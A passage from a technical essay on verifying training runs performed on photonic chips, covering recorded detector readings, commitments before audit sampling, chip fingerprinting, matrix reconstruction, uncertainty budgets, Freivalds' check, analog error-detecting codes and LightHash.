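Training Witnesses cannot work on a photonic chip without changes, because it compares each replayed step with a declared, deterministic update. The update must produce the same result every time from the same weights, optimizer state and data. Suppose an honest operator measures a gradient of −0.300 and raises a phase by 0.0300 radians. When the chip repeats the step, it measures −0.301 and raises the phase by 0.0301 radians. The two results have completely different hashes, so the honest step fails the check.

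The auditor could go back to proof-of-learning and accept any result within a tolerance. The tolerance would have to cover all the optical noise in the step, so an operator could hide a slightly wrong step size or an occasional wrong label inside it.

It seems better to split the step. The operator records the digitized readings and treats them as inputs, like the training data. The update then becomes a function of the old settings, the optimizer state, the data and the readings, and this function is deterministic because it contains only digital arithmetic. For the three-pass method, the split looks like this:

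| Part of the step | What an auditor can do with the record |
|---|---|
| Turn a training example into input fields | Recompute exactly |
| Forward pass through the mesh | Accept the readings as given |
| Apply the nonlinear function; calculate the loss and the adjoint signal | Recompute exactly from the readings and the label |
| Backward pass | Accept the readings as given |
| Rescale and time-reverse the adjoint; prepare the third input | Recompute exactly |
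| Sum pass | Accept the readings as given |
| Subtract the powers, average over examples, apply Adam | Recompute exactly |
| Convert the new phases to heater voltages | Recompute exactly from the calibration |
| Heaters produce those phases | Nothing; this needs a test of the chip |

Digital training offers a precedent for this. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer gives the auditor extra information that removes the small differences between processors, so the auditor can replay the training exactly.

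The split helps catch mistakes and some kinds of cheating. An operator who used the wrong labels would have to explain why the recorded adjoint signal does not follow from the declared ones. The auditor can also check the step size, the update rule and the scale factor. The power readings alone do not reveal the scale factor, but the auditor can recalculate it from the unscaled signal.

The readings remain unproved, and they matter far more than a few rounding errors. In the earlier example, a sum power of 0.01 gave a gradient of −0.30. If the operator records 1.01 instead, the gradient becomes +0.20 and the phase moves the other way. The auditor would not catch this by redoing the arithmetic, because the false reading produces the recorded gradient.

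This also weakens the claims about data. Liu and Sharma require the declared update to be a short program so that substantial outside information can enter the weights only through the training data, but recorded readings provide another route. An operator could calculate gradients for a forbidden dataset on an ordinary computer and then choose sum powers that produce them. The hashes would list only permitted data, a search for the forbidden data would find nothing, and every calculation would be correct. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is right without revealing its inputs, would have the same gap.

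An exact replay therefore shows that the new settings follow from the readings. To verify that the readings came from the declared data on the declared chip, the auditor also needs either physical evidence or a trusted device that signs the readings at the detector.

### The contents and size of the record

A record of one photonic step has to contain everything the digital parts need and enough about the conditions to repeat the optical parts. The record must include the tap powers and the fields at both ends of the mesh for the three-pass method of Hughes and colleagues, as implemented by Pai and colleagues.

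The sizes below assume a 64-channel mesh with 4,096 phase shifters (4,032 in the standard layout plus one on each output) and two bytes per reading, enough to distinguish 65,536 levels.

| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Chip identifier, time, step number, hash of the previous record | Under 0.2 kB per step |
| Hash of the training example and its label | 32 bytes per example |
| Phase-shifter settings before the update | 8 kB per layer, once per step |
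| Fields sent in on the three passes, with scale factors | 0.8 kB per example per layer |
| Detector readings used to work out the emerging fields | 1 kB per example per layer |
| Tap powers from the three passes | 25 kB per example per layer |
| Chip temperature | A few bytes per sensor |
| Hash of the calibration in use | 32 bytes |
| Optimizer state (two running averages per phase shifter, for Adam) | 33 kB per layer, at checkpoints |

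The record should include the temperature so that an auditor who repeats the step can reproduce the conditions. It should also include the calibration file, because the same heater voltage can produce a different phase a few months later. That file should contain the software that converts pixels or detector voltages into powers, and the record should hold the raw values so that the auditor can recheck the conversion.

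The tap powers take up most of the space. With 4,096 phase shifters, three readings per shifter and 2 bytes per reading, they come to about 25 kB per example per layer. A run of 10,000 steps with 100 examples per step and 10 layers would produce about 246 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But the number of phase shifters grows with the square of the number of channels. A mesh with 4,096 channels would have nearly 17 million phase shifters and produce about 100 megabytes per example per layer, so the same run would fill about a petabyte.

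The operator could shrink the record about a hundredfold in this example by storing only the total gradient for each batch, and the auditor could still check the final update. But the auditor could no longer repeat one training example and compare its readings with the record, so I would treat batch totals as a poor substitute.

A chip that uses the all-analog update cannot produce this record because it never digitizes its tap readings. The operator could still commit the inputs, the scale factors and an occasional readout of the settings, but would have to narrow the claim to what those data can support.

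### Committing before the auditor chooses

If the auditor announces its choice of step 512 for inspection before the operator has fixed the record, the operator can run that step honestly, on the right chip with the right data, and invent the rest. If the operator has already committed to all 10,000 records, every one of them has to be good enough to survive inspection.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a share s of the record is false and the auditor inspects k randomly chosen segments, the chance that the operator escapes detection is at most (1 − s)^k. If 10% of the record is false, that limit is 35% with 10 segments inspected and below 5% with 29. In their experiments with 10% of the run missing, between 31% and 49% of the forgeries passed 10 inspections, depending on the type of network. The formula assumes that a false segment always fails inspection. Noisy optical readings may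 let some pass, so the real chance of escape could be higher.

Looking for suspicious patterns in the record is a poor substitute for repeating steps. Nguyen and colleagues filled the missing parts of each forged run with genuine statistics from earlier in that run, plus a little noise. Given one forged and one honest run, their best detector gave the forged run the higher anomaly score at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator with months of genuine tap readings could presumably fill gaps in a forged record the same way.

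The auditor must also keep secret which segments it will check later. Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by letting the trainer commit to one pass through the data at a time, keep the segments the auditor draws and delete the rest. But if the trainer knows there will be 10 draws and has already seen all 10, it can safely invent the remaining segments. They suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer can't use past draws to predict future ones.

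Noisy readings create another problem if the choice of what to inspect depends on a hash of the record, as in Training Witnesses. An operator could keep changing the last digit of one reading, which no replay could dispute, until the resulting hash triggered no inspection. Liu and Sharma block this by mixing in a secret that the trainer does not know and that changes after every use. An auditor who doubts that the secret is safe can draw random numbers independently once the commitment arrives. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), another system for checking digital training, also requires the evidence to be committed before the randomness is revealed.

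Shavit proposes that the developer commit to the training data and settings before training starts, when it does not yet know how the run will turn out, though he notes that this is difficult when the data are generated during training. For a photonic run, the commitment should also include the rule for discarding bad readings. Detectors saturate and chips drift, so an honest operator will sometimes have to repeat a measurement. Without a rule, a dishonest operator could repeat each measurement until the noise favored the result it wanted, and the record would still contain only genuine readings.

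During the run, the operator should send commitments to the auditor soon after each step. A commitment shows only that the record existed by the time the commitment arrived, so an operator who can wait until the end of the month could write the record at any time before then.

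## Confirming which chip ran and how it responds

A committed record may still contain readings from the wrong chip, or from the right chip with a badly calibrated detector. An auditor has to test the hardware to find out. Researchers have developed suitable tests for other purposes, mainly device authentication and quantum optics, so we are inferring that they would also work in an audit of training.

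### Fabrication errors as a fingerprint

The small fabrication differences that tie a training record to one chip also make that chip recognizable. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a device whose response to a given input, called a challenge, depends on random manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce at will. To enroll the device, someone records its responses to many challenges. A verifier later repeats some of those challenges and accepts the device if the new responses are close enough to the stored ones.

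On a mesh, the challenge can be a set of heater settings and a choice of input port, and the response is the pattern of light at the outputs. Smith and Jacinto (2020) proposed this use in *Reconfigurable Integrated Optical Interferometer Network-based Physically Unclonable Function* and estimated that their device had about 6.85 × 10³⁵ challenge-response pairs.

The best evidence that the method can distinguish two chips of the same design comes from Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint*. They used two commercial processors, each with a mesh of 72 interferometers. For each challenge, they measured 27 outputs at 168 closely spaced wavelengths and compared the brightness of neighboring groups of wavelengths, which gave 1,107 bits. When they repeated a challenge on the same chip, 4.9% of the bits differed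 on average and 22.1% at worst. Between the two chips, 50% differed on average and at least 43% in every comparison. An auditor who accepted a chip when fewer than a third of the bits differed would have made no mistakes on these data, which cover only two chips and 25 sets of phase settings.

Arnal Martínez and colleagues also tried to make one chip imitate the other. They measured the built-in phase offset of every interferometer on both chips and adjusted the heaters on one to compensate for the differences. In a simpler 26-bit test, this reduced the share of differing bits from 44.5% to 29.1%, still about ten times the share when a single chip repeated the test. They attribute the remaining mismatch to differences in splitters, losses and detectors. Since the detectors are part of the fingerprint, an operator who replaced a faulty one might have to enroll the chip again.

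Some published error rates are less informative than they look. Sarantoglou, Tzekas and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Secure Physical Unclonable Function enabled by Silicon Photonics Integrated Circuits*, tested a single chip, a mesh of 15 MZIs. They found that 2.6% of bits differed between repeats over half an hour, compared with 46% between different challenges. Their equal error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ comes from a simulation of a protocol that uses single photons. It means that a verifier can set the threshold so that the chance of accepting a wrong chip and the chance of rejecting the right one are both 10⁻¹⁴.

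In *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions*, Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues (2025) used a trained network's weights as the fingerprint. A chip filtered a distorted telecommunications signal, and a computer learned the weights that best recovered the data. Because the weights compensate for the chip's particular flaws, they carry traces of the hardware. In one configuration, the equal error rate, extrapolated from curves fitted to the data, was 2 in 10 million. This is close to the link an auditor wants between the result of training and the chip, but the experiment again used one chip and varied its settings to stand in for others.

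A fingerprint taken after the run identifies only the chip being tested. The auditor therefore needs to enroll the chip before training starts, then check after the run that the same chip still produces the recorded readings when given the recorded inputs and settings.

### The NEUROPULS design

The European project NEUROPULS, which began in January 2023, aims to build PUFs into a photonic accelerator. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) describes a photonic PUF on the same chip as the accelerator and a second PUF in the memory of the electronic control chip. The design combines the two responses, so replacing either chip changes the result. The verifier receives the first challenge-response pair at manufacture, and each later session replaces it with a new, encrypted one. The project's plan, *NEUROPULS*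 (2023), also includes signing the accelerator's output data.

The design could also help an auditor check the control software, which computes the loss and the adjoint signal. The verifier sends a challenge, and the device hashes its own memory in an order that depends on the PUF's responses. The device must return the final hash within a time limit too short to hide altered code. The verifier needs a model of the PUF to compute the correct hash. This is a problem in an audit, because an operator who owns the device could presumably build such a model too.

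This hardware is not ready for an audit. According to CORDIS's *NEUROmorphic energy-efficient secure accelerators based on Phase change materials aUgmented siLicon photonicS*, a progress report to June 2025, fabrication was still under way and the team was studying how well the physical unclonable functions (PUFs) withstand temperature changes, noise and machine-learning attacks. The photonic PUF is also a separate structure beside the accelerator, so it would identify the chip without testing the mesh that does the training.

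### Reconstructing the matrix

To learn how a mesh responds, the auditor sends in known light, measures what comes out and works out the matrix. Rahimi-Keshari, Broome and colleagues (2012), in *Direct characterization of linear-optical networks*, give a simple procedure that needs only a laser and light detectors:

1. Send light into one input at a time and measure every output. The square root of each output's share of the power is the size of one matrix entry.
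2. Split the laser into two equal beams, send one into input 1 and the other into input 2, and slowly vary their relative phase. Each output brightens and dims, and the point at which it peaks gives the phase of a matrix entry.
3. Repeat step 2 with input 1 and each of the remaining inputs.

The 60-degree MZI described earlier has the entries 0.5 and 0.866 in its first row and 0.866 and −0.5 in its second. One unit of power in the first input gives 0.25 and 0.75 at the outputs, and one unit in the second gives 0.75 and 0.25. The square roots of these powers give the sizes of the entries but don't show which is negative. With one unit in each input, the power at each output varies between 0.13 and 1.87 as the relative phase of the inputs changes. One output has its highest power when the other has its lowest, which shows that one entry has a different sign from the other three.

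It does not reveal which entry has the minus sign. At −60 degrees the minus sign moves from the last entry to the first, and the outputs swing in the same way. The auditor has to know the relative phase of the beams as they enter the chip to distinguish the two settings. *Fast reconstruction of programmable integrated interferometers* (2023) notes more generally that common methods leave the phases at the inputs and outputs undetermined. Training depends on those phases because the operator has to reverse them for the sum pass. The Stanford chip has an extra waveguide that serves as a phase reference, and an auditor would need access to something similar.

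The procedure requires 2N − 1 arrangements of the input light for N channels, or 127 for a 64-channel mesh. Rahimi-Keshari and colleagues tried it on a six-channel network of optical fiber and used the resulting matrix to predict how pairs of photons would interfere in the network. The predictions agreed closely with a separate measurement.

But a reconstructed matrix is valid for only one group of heater settings, and training changes the settings at every step, so the auditor also needs a chip model that predicts the matrix for any settings. Fyrillas, Faure and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable machine learning-assisted clear-box characterization for optimally controlled photonic circuits*, fitted one to a 12-channel mesh with 126 phase shifters. They swept each heater in turn, then applied random voltages and adjusted the model until its predictions matched the measured outputs. The model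 covers phase offsets, splitter ratios, losses at the ports and the effect of every heater on every phase shifter. When they used it to program 100 random matrices, the average agreement score was 99.77%. That score compares the sizes of the matrix entries but ignores their phases, so it is weaker evidence about training than about ordinary use.

The number of measurements grows roughly with the square of the number of phase shifters. The 12-channel mesh needs about 16,000. A 64-channel mesh with 4,096 phase shifters would need almost 17 million, which would take nearly three weeks at an assumed ten measurements a second. An auditor could save time by assuming that distant heaters do not affect each other, but might miss cases where they do.

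An auditor whose model of the chip leaves out a physical effect might accuse an honest operator. In *Resource-efficient crosstalk mitigation for the high-fidelity operation of photonic integrated circuits*, Fyrillas, Heurtel and colleagues (2025) showed that heat also shifts the phase of light in stretches of waveguide that have no heater. Ignoring this effect lowered the agreement score to 99.3% in a simulated six-channel chip. For one simulated 12-channel layout, a model without the effect could not fit the data at all.

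An accurate model of the chip also weakens the fingerprint. An operator cannot manufacture a copy of the chip, but 16,000 fitted numbers may be enough to predict its response to any of those 10³⁵ challenges. If the operator only sends answers over a network, a computer running the model could be producing them. The auditor should attend in person, connect an independent laser and power meter, and check that the fibers lead to the chip.

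### What the ports leave open

Even a perfect measurement of the chip's matrix would not verify the gradient, because the operator measures gradients at optical taps inside the chip. A tap could register half the light it should without changing the outputs. Pai and colleagues found that the taps on their chip differed in efficiency and identified this as a source of gradient error.

Sending known light past a tap helps, but it doesn't fully determine how the route and the tap respond. Suppose 1 milliwatt enters a route with a single tap and 0.49 milliwatts leaves at the far end. The tap registers 0.021 milliwatts, and it registers the same amount when the light is sent the other way. Each half of the route might transmit 70% of the light, with the tap registering 3% in both directions. Or the first half might transmit 75% and the second 65.3%, with the tap registering 2.8% of forward light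 and 3.2% of backward light. Both explanations fit because there are only three measurements for four unknowns.

The auditor can instead check the gradient without using the taps, by nudging a phase shifter and measuring the change at the outputs. For the 60-degree MZI trained toward an equal split, the formula gave a slope of −0.108. The loss is 0.0351 at 58 degrees and 0.0276 at 62 degrees. Dividing the difference by the 4-degree step, in radians, gives −0.108 again. If each output power has a random error of 0.001, the slope has an error of about 0.005, or 5%. An error in the size of the nudge causes a proportional error in the slope, so the heater needs its own calibration. An auditor could do this for a few dozen phase shifters chosen at random and compare the slopes with the operator's tap readings.

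### An uncertainty budget for one gradient

To decide whether two such numbers disagree, the auditor needs to know how large an honest error could be. An uncertainty budget lists each source of error with its typical size and its effect on the result. If the errors are independent, the standard rule in measurement science is to square the effects, add them and take the square root. When only an upper limit on an error is known, and no value within that limit is known to be more likely than another, the usual practice is to divide the limit by √3 to estimate its typical size.

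The budget below applies this to the three-pass formula in two cases, both with a forward field of size 0.6 and an adjoint field of size 0.5. The gradient is −0.30 when the fields are a quarter-cycle apart and zero when they are in phase. The effects are calculated, and several of the sizes are assumed because no suitable published value was found.

| Source of error | Size used | Effect at −0.30 | Effect at zero |
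|---|---|---|---|
| Detector noise | 1% of each power (assumed) | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
| Tap sensitivity, both directions | 5% (assumed) | 0.0150 | 0 |
| Difference in tap sensitivity between directions | 5% (assumed) | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Phase calibration | 1.8 degrees | 0.0001 | 0.0094 |
| Loss remaining after correction | 2% (assumed) | 0.0011 | 0.0050 |
| Heat from neighboring heaters | 1.6 degrees | 0.0001 | 0.0082 |
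| Drift between passes | 0.24% of each power | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| **Combined** | | **0.016** | **0.015** |

The phase calibration figure is the smaller of two errors that Pai and colleagues used in simulations. The heat and drift figures come from the silicon nitride mesh of Sarantoglou and colleagues. They turned one heater up fully and saw the power at the nearest MZI change by less than 0.2 decibels, or about 5%. At an MZI that splits light equally, that is a phase shift of at most 2.7 degrees, and dividing by √3 gives 1.6 degrees. In repeated readings, each output's share of the light varied by about 0.0024, mainly, they thought, because of the fiber that brings in the laser light. Applying these numbers to another chip is a rough approximation.

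The measured value plus or minus twice the combined uncertainty gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. For the strong gradient, that range is about −0.33 to −0.27. The total uncertainty is almost the same when the gradient is near zero, but there it comes mainly from phase errors and heat, whereas for the strong gradient it comes mainly from tap sensitivity. Better detectors would not help in either case. Averaging a hundred readings would lower the total at zero only from 0.0153 to 0.0148.

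*Experimental evaluation of digitally-verifiable photonic computing for blockchain and cryptocurrency*, by Pai, Park and colleagues (2022), gives some support for combining the errors this way. They studied meshes that must give exactly the right digital answer. In their simulations, phase, splitter and loss errors added as squares, and the total grew in proportion to the number of channels, so a large mesh may have a much worse error budget than this one. They also note that averaging several copies of a circuit works only if their errors are unrelated.

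### When the operator supplies the calibration

The budget can be no more reliable than the calibrations behind it. Metrologists call a result traceable if a documented chain of comparisons connects it to an accepted reference, such as a national standard for optical power, with a stated uncertainty at every link. A laboratory might compare the auditor's power meter with a better meter, which a national institute has compared with its own standard. Traceability applies to a result, not an instrument, so a meter's certificate does not cover a reading taken at a different wavelength or long after the calibration expired.

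In photonic training, the last step in the measurement chain is the file that converts camera pixels or detector voltages into powers. If the operator writes that file, the conversion depends on the party under audit. If the file lists half the true sensitivity for one tap, the software doubles every power from that tap, and therefore the gradient, at each of 10,000 steps. Redoing the arithmetic would not reveal the error, as with any false reading.

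To make the readings traceable, the operator would have to hand over the raw calibration data, with dates, temperatures, wavelengths and uncertainties, and let someone independent repeat at least a sample of the calibrations. That could be a lot of work, because on the lithium niobate core the researchers individually calibrated the electrical controls, the response of each device, the detectors and the output offsets across 256 channels.

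The auditor can use a traceable power meter at the ports. The taps are harder to calibrate because measurements from outside the chip cannot separate a tap's sensitivity from the losses around it. It may be most promising for the manufacturer or an independent laboratory to measure the taps before the operator receives the chip. The taps would not need an accurate absolute scale. If every tap read 5% high in both directions, plain gradient descent would behave as if the step size were 5% larger. Differences between taps matter more because they change the direction of the update.

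### Blind tests and the time between them

An operator who knows the test inputs in advance can tune the chip for them or prepare the answers. In a blind test, the operator commits to its calibration file before the auditor chooses the heater settings, the input light and the adjoint signal. The operator then returns the tap readings while the auditor measures the outputs. For a few phase shifters, the auditor then compares the gradient calculated from the tap readings with the slope measured by changing the phase slightly.

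With uncertainties of 0.016 and 0.005, the two values should agree to within about 0.034 in 95% of honest comparisons, so a single larger difference proves little. A tap that repeatedly errs in the same direction deserves investigation.

The interval between tests should depend on drift. If a phase offset moves by 0.1 degrees an hour, it will use up the 1.8-degree allowance for phase calibration in 18 hours, and testing every six hours would limit drift between tests to a third of the allowance. There are few measurements of drift. The lithium niobate core showed no measurable drift over two hours, and the silicon nitride repeats covered 30 minutes on a chip held to within about 0.1 °C. Neither is much of a guide to a run lasting months. An auditor might start with a test every two hours, or 360 in a 30-day run, and lengthen the interval if the results stay stable. A restart, repair or new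 calibration file should trigger an extra test.

Tests at fixed times can miss errors even when the operator is honest. If the building warms up every afternoon and the auditor tests every morning, all the tests may pass while half the training happens at the wrong temperature. Random timing solves this and makes it harder for a dishonest operator to prepare.

The operator must also be unable to recognize a test. Random light patterns don't resemble training data, so control software could detect them, load the correct calibration for the test and then switch back. Tests built from ordinary training examples and recent heater settings would be harder to spot. But an auditor who arrives with a laser and a power meter cannot hide the test. A test that the operator runs remotely can go unnoticed, but the operator could answer it from a simulation. Passing shows only that a particular chip responded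 correctly at a particular time. The operator could disconnect it a minute later and record simulated readings until the next visit, so the auditor also needs evidence covering the time between visits, such as seals on the equipment or detectors that sign each reading.

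## Checking single optical results with digital arithmetic

Between visits the auditor has only the record, but the readings in it have to agree with one another. An auditor with a good chip model can work out a layer's matrix from the recorded settings and repeat the multiplication on a computer. But this takes as much arithmetic as running the layer digitally, which operators would use photonic hardware to avoid. Other ways to check a matrix product take less arithmetic, but noise weakens them, and on a mesh they cannot check the gradients, which need a different test.

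### A random check of a matrix product

The best-known method is Freivalds' check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. It works because multiplying a sum of vectors by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector and adding the results. The auditor tosses a coin for each input vector, adds up the inputs that came up heads, and multiplies the sum by the matrix once. The result should equal the sum of the recorded outputs for those inputs.

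For example, suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the inputs are (1, 0) and (2, 1). The correct outputs are (1, 3) and (4, 10), but the operator has recorded the second as (4, 11). If both coins come up heads, the inputs add up to (3, 1), which the matrix turns into (5, 13). The recorded outputs add up to (5, 14), so the auditor has found an error. If only the first coin comes up heads, the false output is not in the total and the check passes.

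One round misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, according to *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026), so ten independent rounds miss it less than once in 1,000 times. The auditor can also multiply each vector by a random number from a large range instead of tossing coins. In exact arithmetic, a single round is then nearly certain to find the error. The randomness is essential, because the same paper proves that the number of operations in a check that is never wrong grows with matrix size at the same rate as in multiplication itself.

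For a 64 × 64 matrix and 1,000 input vectors, the saving is large. Recomputing every output takes 64 × 64 × 1,000 multiplications, or about 4.1 million. With random multipliers, the check takes 64,000 to combine the inputs, 64,000 to combine the recorded outputs and 4,096 to apply the matrix, which is about 132,000 in total and 31 times fewer. (Complex fields need about four times as many in both cases.)

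The check saves computation when the same matrix is used on many inputs. *Maverick* (2026), a system for checking language-model computations, notes that for a single input vector the check takes about as much computation as the multiplication. The Stanford team updated its network after every training example, so each matrix had only one input and an auditor would save nothing. The lithium niobate core used the same weights for 200 examples before each update, which suits the check much better.

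Freivalds' check also does not always save time, even though it uses fewer multiplications. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that on an Nvidia H100 processor, ten rounds of the check took 185% as long as the multiplication itself for square matrices with 1,024 rows, and 0.48% as long for matrices with 32,768 rows. For small photonic runs, the auditor may as well recompute everything. The earlier example of 30 million passes through a 64-channel mesh requires about 500 billion multiplications, including those needed for complex fields, and a computer that does 100 billion a second would finish in five seconds. Freivalds' check becomes worthwhile for much larger runs, which are also the ones where photonic hardware might be useful.

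The operator must not know the random numbers in advance. In tests on digital AI chips, Alpay and Başaran (2026, *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*) used their knowledge of the random vector to alter a product by 50% of its overall size, and it still passed because the alterations canceled in the combination that the check examined. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the claimed product before drawing the vectors.

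Alpay and Başaran suggest deriving the vector from a hash of the claimed result, so that nobody has to be online to choose it. With optical readings, this has the same weakness as using a hash to choose which steps to inspect, so it would be safer for the auditor to draw the vector after receiving the commitment.

### Noise in the combined result

Because the readings are noisy, the comparison needs a tolerance. Alpay and Başaran measured the mismatch for correct products on each chip and set the tolerance at three times the largest value. With 16-bit numbers, the mismatch for correct products was about 0.02%, and a single flipped bit in one product raised it to 0.2%, well above the tolerance of 0.06%. Errors smaller than the tolerance go unnoticed. In tests for *Kernel Contracts*, the check found none of the errors that were half the size of its threshold and all of those that were one and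 a half times the threshold.

Combining many optical results makes this worse. Suppose each output has a typical size of 0.125 and a random error of 0.001, and the auditor adds or subtracts each of 1,000 output vectors at random. The errors partly cancel, but the combined error still grows by a factor of the square root of 1,000, to about 0.032. If every output in one vector is wrong by 0.01, the mistake is ten times the noise and would be obvious if the auditor checked that vector alone. In the combined result, it is only a third of the noise, so the auditor would almost certainly miss it.

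Combining the 64 outputs of each vector, instead of the 1,000 vectors, avoids most of this problem. The auditor combines the rows of the matrix with random signs and uses the result to predict one number for each input vector. *Maverick* describes the check in this form. The general count is again about 132,000 multiplications, but the noise grows only eightfold, to 0.008, and each vector has its own result. For the vector with the 0.01 errors, the mismatch would typically be about 0.08, but it could be smaller by chance. With a tolerance of three times the noise, by calculation, one round would miss that vector about 24% of the time, and three rounds about 1% of the time. In each round, roughly three in 1,000 honestly reported vectors would also exceed the tolerance, and the auditor could recompute those in full using 4,096 multiplications each.

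These figures assume that the auditor knows the matrix exactly. On the Stockholm chip, the chip model's prediction error was roughly nine times that of repeated readings, so an auditor using such a model would need a much looser tolerance. During a visit, the auditor could use the chip itself instead. *Slalom* (2018), an early system for checking neural networks, applies a layer to a random combination of inputs and compares the result with the same combination of claimed outputs. On a mesh, the auditor could send in the combined input as light, which takes one pass instead of 1,000 and doesn't require a chip model. If the operator had filled the record with simulated outputs, the real chip would probably produce a different result.

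### Codes that detect errors

Another approach is to build the check into the matrix, so that every output comes with extra numbers that must agree with it. *Fault-Tolerant Dot-Product Engines* (Roth, 2017) gives a simple example for analog hardware that multiplies whole numbers. The designer adds a column that makes the sum of each row even, so the outputs must add up to an even number whatever the input. If the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 2 and the hardware returns 1, 2, 0 and 2, the odd total reveals the error.

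Continuous outputs have no odd or even total to check, so the designer makes them add up to zero and allows for noise. If noise can shift each of 64 outputs by up to δ, the total can be as far as 64δ from zero without any fault, so the alarm threshold must be 64δ. Noise can also cancel up to 64δ of a real fault, so the check is certain to catch a fault only if it shifts the total by more than 128δ.

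Using more check outputs lowers the detection threshold but leaves fewer useful outputs. *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves how low the threshold can go for many combinations of useful and check outputs. For 64 outputs in total, its formula gives a lowest possible threshold of 16δ with 8 check outputs and 8δ with 16. If δ is 0.003, using a quarter of the outputs for checking gives a threshold of at least 0.024, so a single fault of 0.02 can still escape detection.

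*A blueprint for precise and fault-tolerant analog neural networks* (Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues, 2023) proposes a code for whole numbers that would work on photonic chips. It stores each number as its remainders after division by several small numbers. If the valid range is 0 to 14, the remainders for 3 and 5 are enough to identify a number, and a third remainder, for 7, serves as a check. The number 11 has remainders 2, 1 and 4. If noise changes the 1 to a 2, the smallest number that fits all three remainders is 32, which is outside the valid range, so the error is detected. One extra remainder detects any single wrong remainder, and two extra remainders can correct it.

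These codes are designed to catch accidental errors. An operator who invents a result can also calculate matching check values, because the code contains no secret and nobody makes a random choice afterwards. The analog codes also assume that only a few outputs have large errors. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* that the available codes for handling several such errors cover only a narrow range of sizes. In a mesh, a single faulty MZI near the input can disturb many outputs, so the assumption may not hold. Codes could still help an honest operator find faults, but they give an auditor little protection against fraud.

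### LightHash

In their blockchain study, Pai and colleagues designed a calculation called LightHash whose optical result a digital computer can reproduce bit for bit. They needed exact agreement because cryptocurrency miners compete to solve puzzles, and every machine in the network must be able to confirm a solution. Bitcoin's puzzles use a digital hash function, and LightHash inserts a multiplication by a photonic mesh between two such hashes.

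1. A digital hash turns the transaction data into 256 bits. Modulators encode each bit as light with a value of 1 or −1.
2. The mesh multiplies groups of N values by a matrix whose entries come from a set of K whole numbers spaced two apart. With K = 2 they are −1 and 1, and with K = 4 they are −3, −1, 1 and 3.
3. A detector measures the power at each output. An electronic comparator returns 1 if the power is above a threshold and 0 if it is below.
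4. After enough groups to produce 256 new bits, a computer combines them with the original bits and hashes the result again.

Because the exact outputs are whole numbers, the chip can tolerate some measurement error. With N = 4 and K = 2, a matrix row of (1, −1, 1, 1) and an input of (1, −1, −1, 1) give an output of 2. The only possible outputs are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. If the threshold is at a magnitude of 1, halfway between 0 and 2, the chip can measure 2.3 or 1.6 instead of 2 and still return the correct bit.

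An error larger than 1 can change a bit, and a single wrong bit makes the whole hash wrong. Pai and colleagues aim for at most 1% of hashes to be wrong, which allows an error rate of about 0.004% for each of a hash's 256 bits. If the output errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, an error has to be four standard deviations to reach 1, which happens about 0.003% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it happens 2.3% of the time, and a large share of the hashes would be wrong. Small improvements in the hardware can therefore make a large difference to whether the method is feasible.

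The full formula for the phase, splitter and loss errors mentioned earlier is

σ_out² ≈ N²K²(k₁σ_phase² + k₂σ_splitter² + k₃σ_loss²),

where σ_out is the standard deviation of the output error, the other σ's are the errors in individual components, and the k's are constants fitted to simulations. Doubling K doubles the output error, just as doubling the number of channels does. In the simulations, a 32-channel mesh with K = 2 was feasible with component errors of about 0.01 radians in phase and splitting and 0.03 decibels in loss. That phase error is 0.6 degrees, a third of the calibration error in the uncertainty budget for one gradient, and a 64-channel mesh would need to halve it again.

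One remedy is to average the results of R circuits, which divides the error by √R if their errors are unrelated. To keep the errors unrelated, Pai and colleagues rearrange the internal steps of each circuit so that the circuits have different phase settings but the same overall matrix.

The test used the Stanford training chip with four channels, values of K from 2 to 9, and 250 random matrices for each value. The output error grew roughly in proportion to K. Averaging four arrangements reduced the rate of growth by about 41%, slightly less than the 50% expected from independent errors. The evidence is limited because the test used one small chip in place of many, and a computer did part of the multiplication.

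With outputs like these, an auditor would not need a tolerance and could recalculate every bit on a computer and require an exact match. A match would show that the answer was right, but not that the chip produced it, because the operator could have calculated it digitally or, for a small mesh, looked it up. Pai and colleagues point out that with four channels and K = 9 there are only 104,976 combinations of matrix row and input, few enough to store in a computer's memory. With 64 channels and K = 2 there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to store.

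### The cost of rounding gradients

A gradient in a mesh can take any value within its range, so there are no gaps between valid values to absorb errors. The operator could round the gradient, but only in very coarse steps. With a forward field of 0.6 and an adjoint field of 0.5, the gradient lies between −0.30 and 0.30, and the uncertainty budget gives an error of about 0.016. The same four-standard-deviation margin as in LightHash requires steps of about 0.13, which leaves five possible values: −0.26, −0.13, 0, 0.13 and 0.26. The gradient of −0.006 from the earlier example would round to zero, and the weight would stop updating.

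Even coarse rounding would not make the optical and digital gradients agree exactly. LightHash works because its true output is always a whole number, but a true gradient can fall anywhere, including right beside the boundary between two rounded values. If true gradients are spread evenly, about one in ten would round to the wrong value. A mesh with 4,096 phase shifters would then produce about 400 mismatches in a training step that was done honestly.

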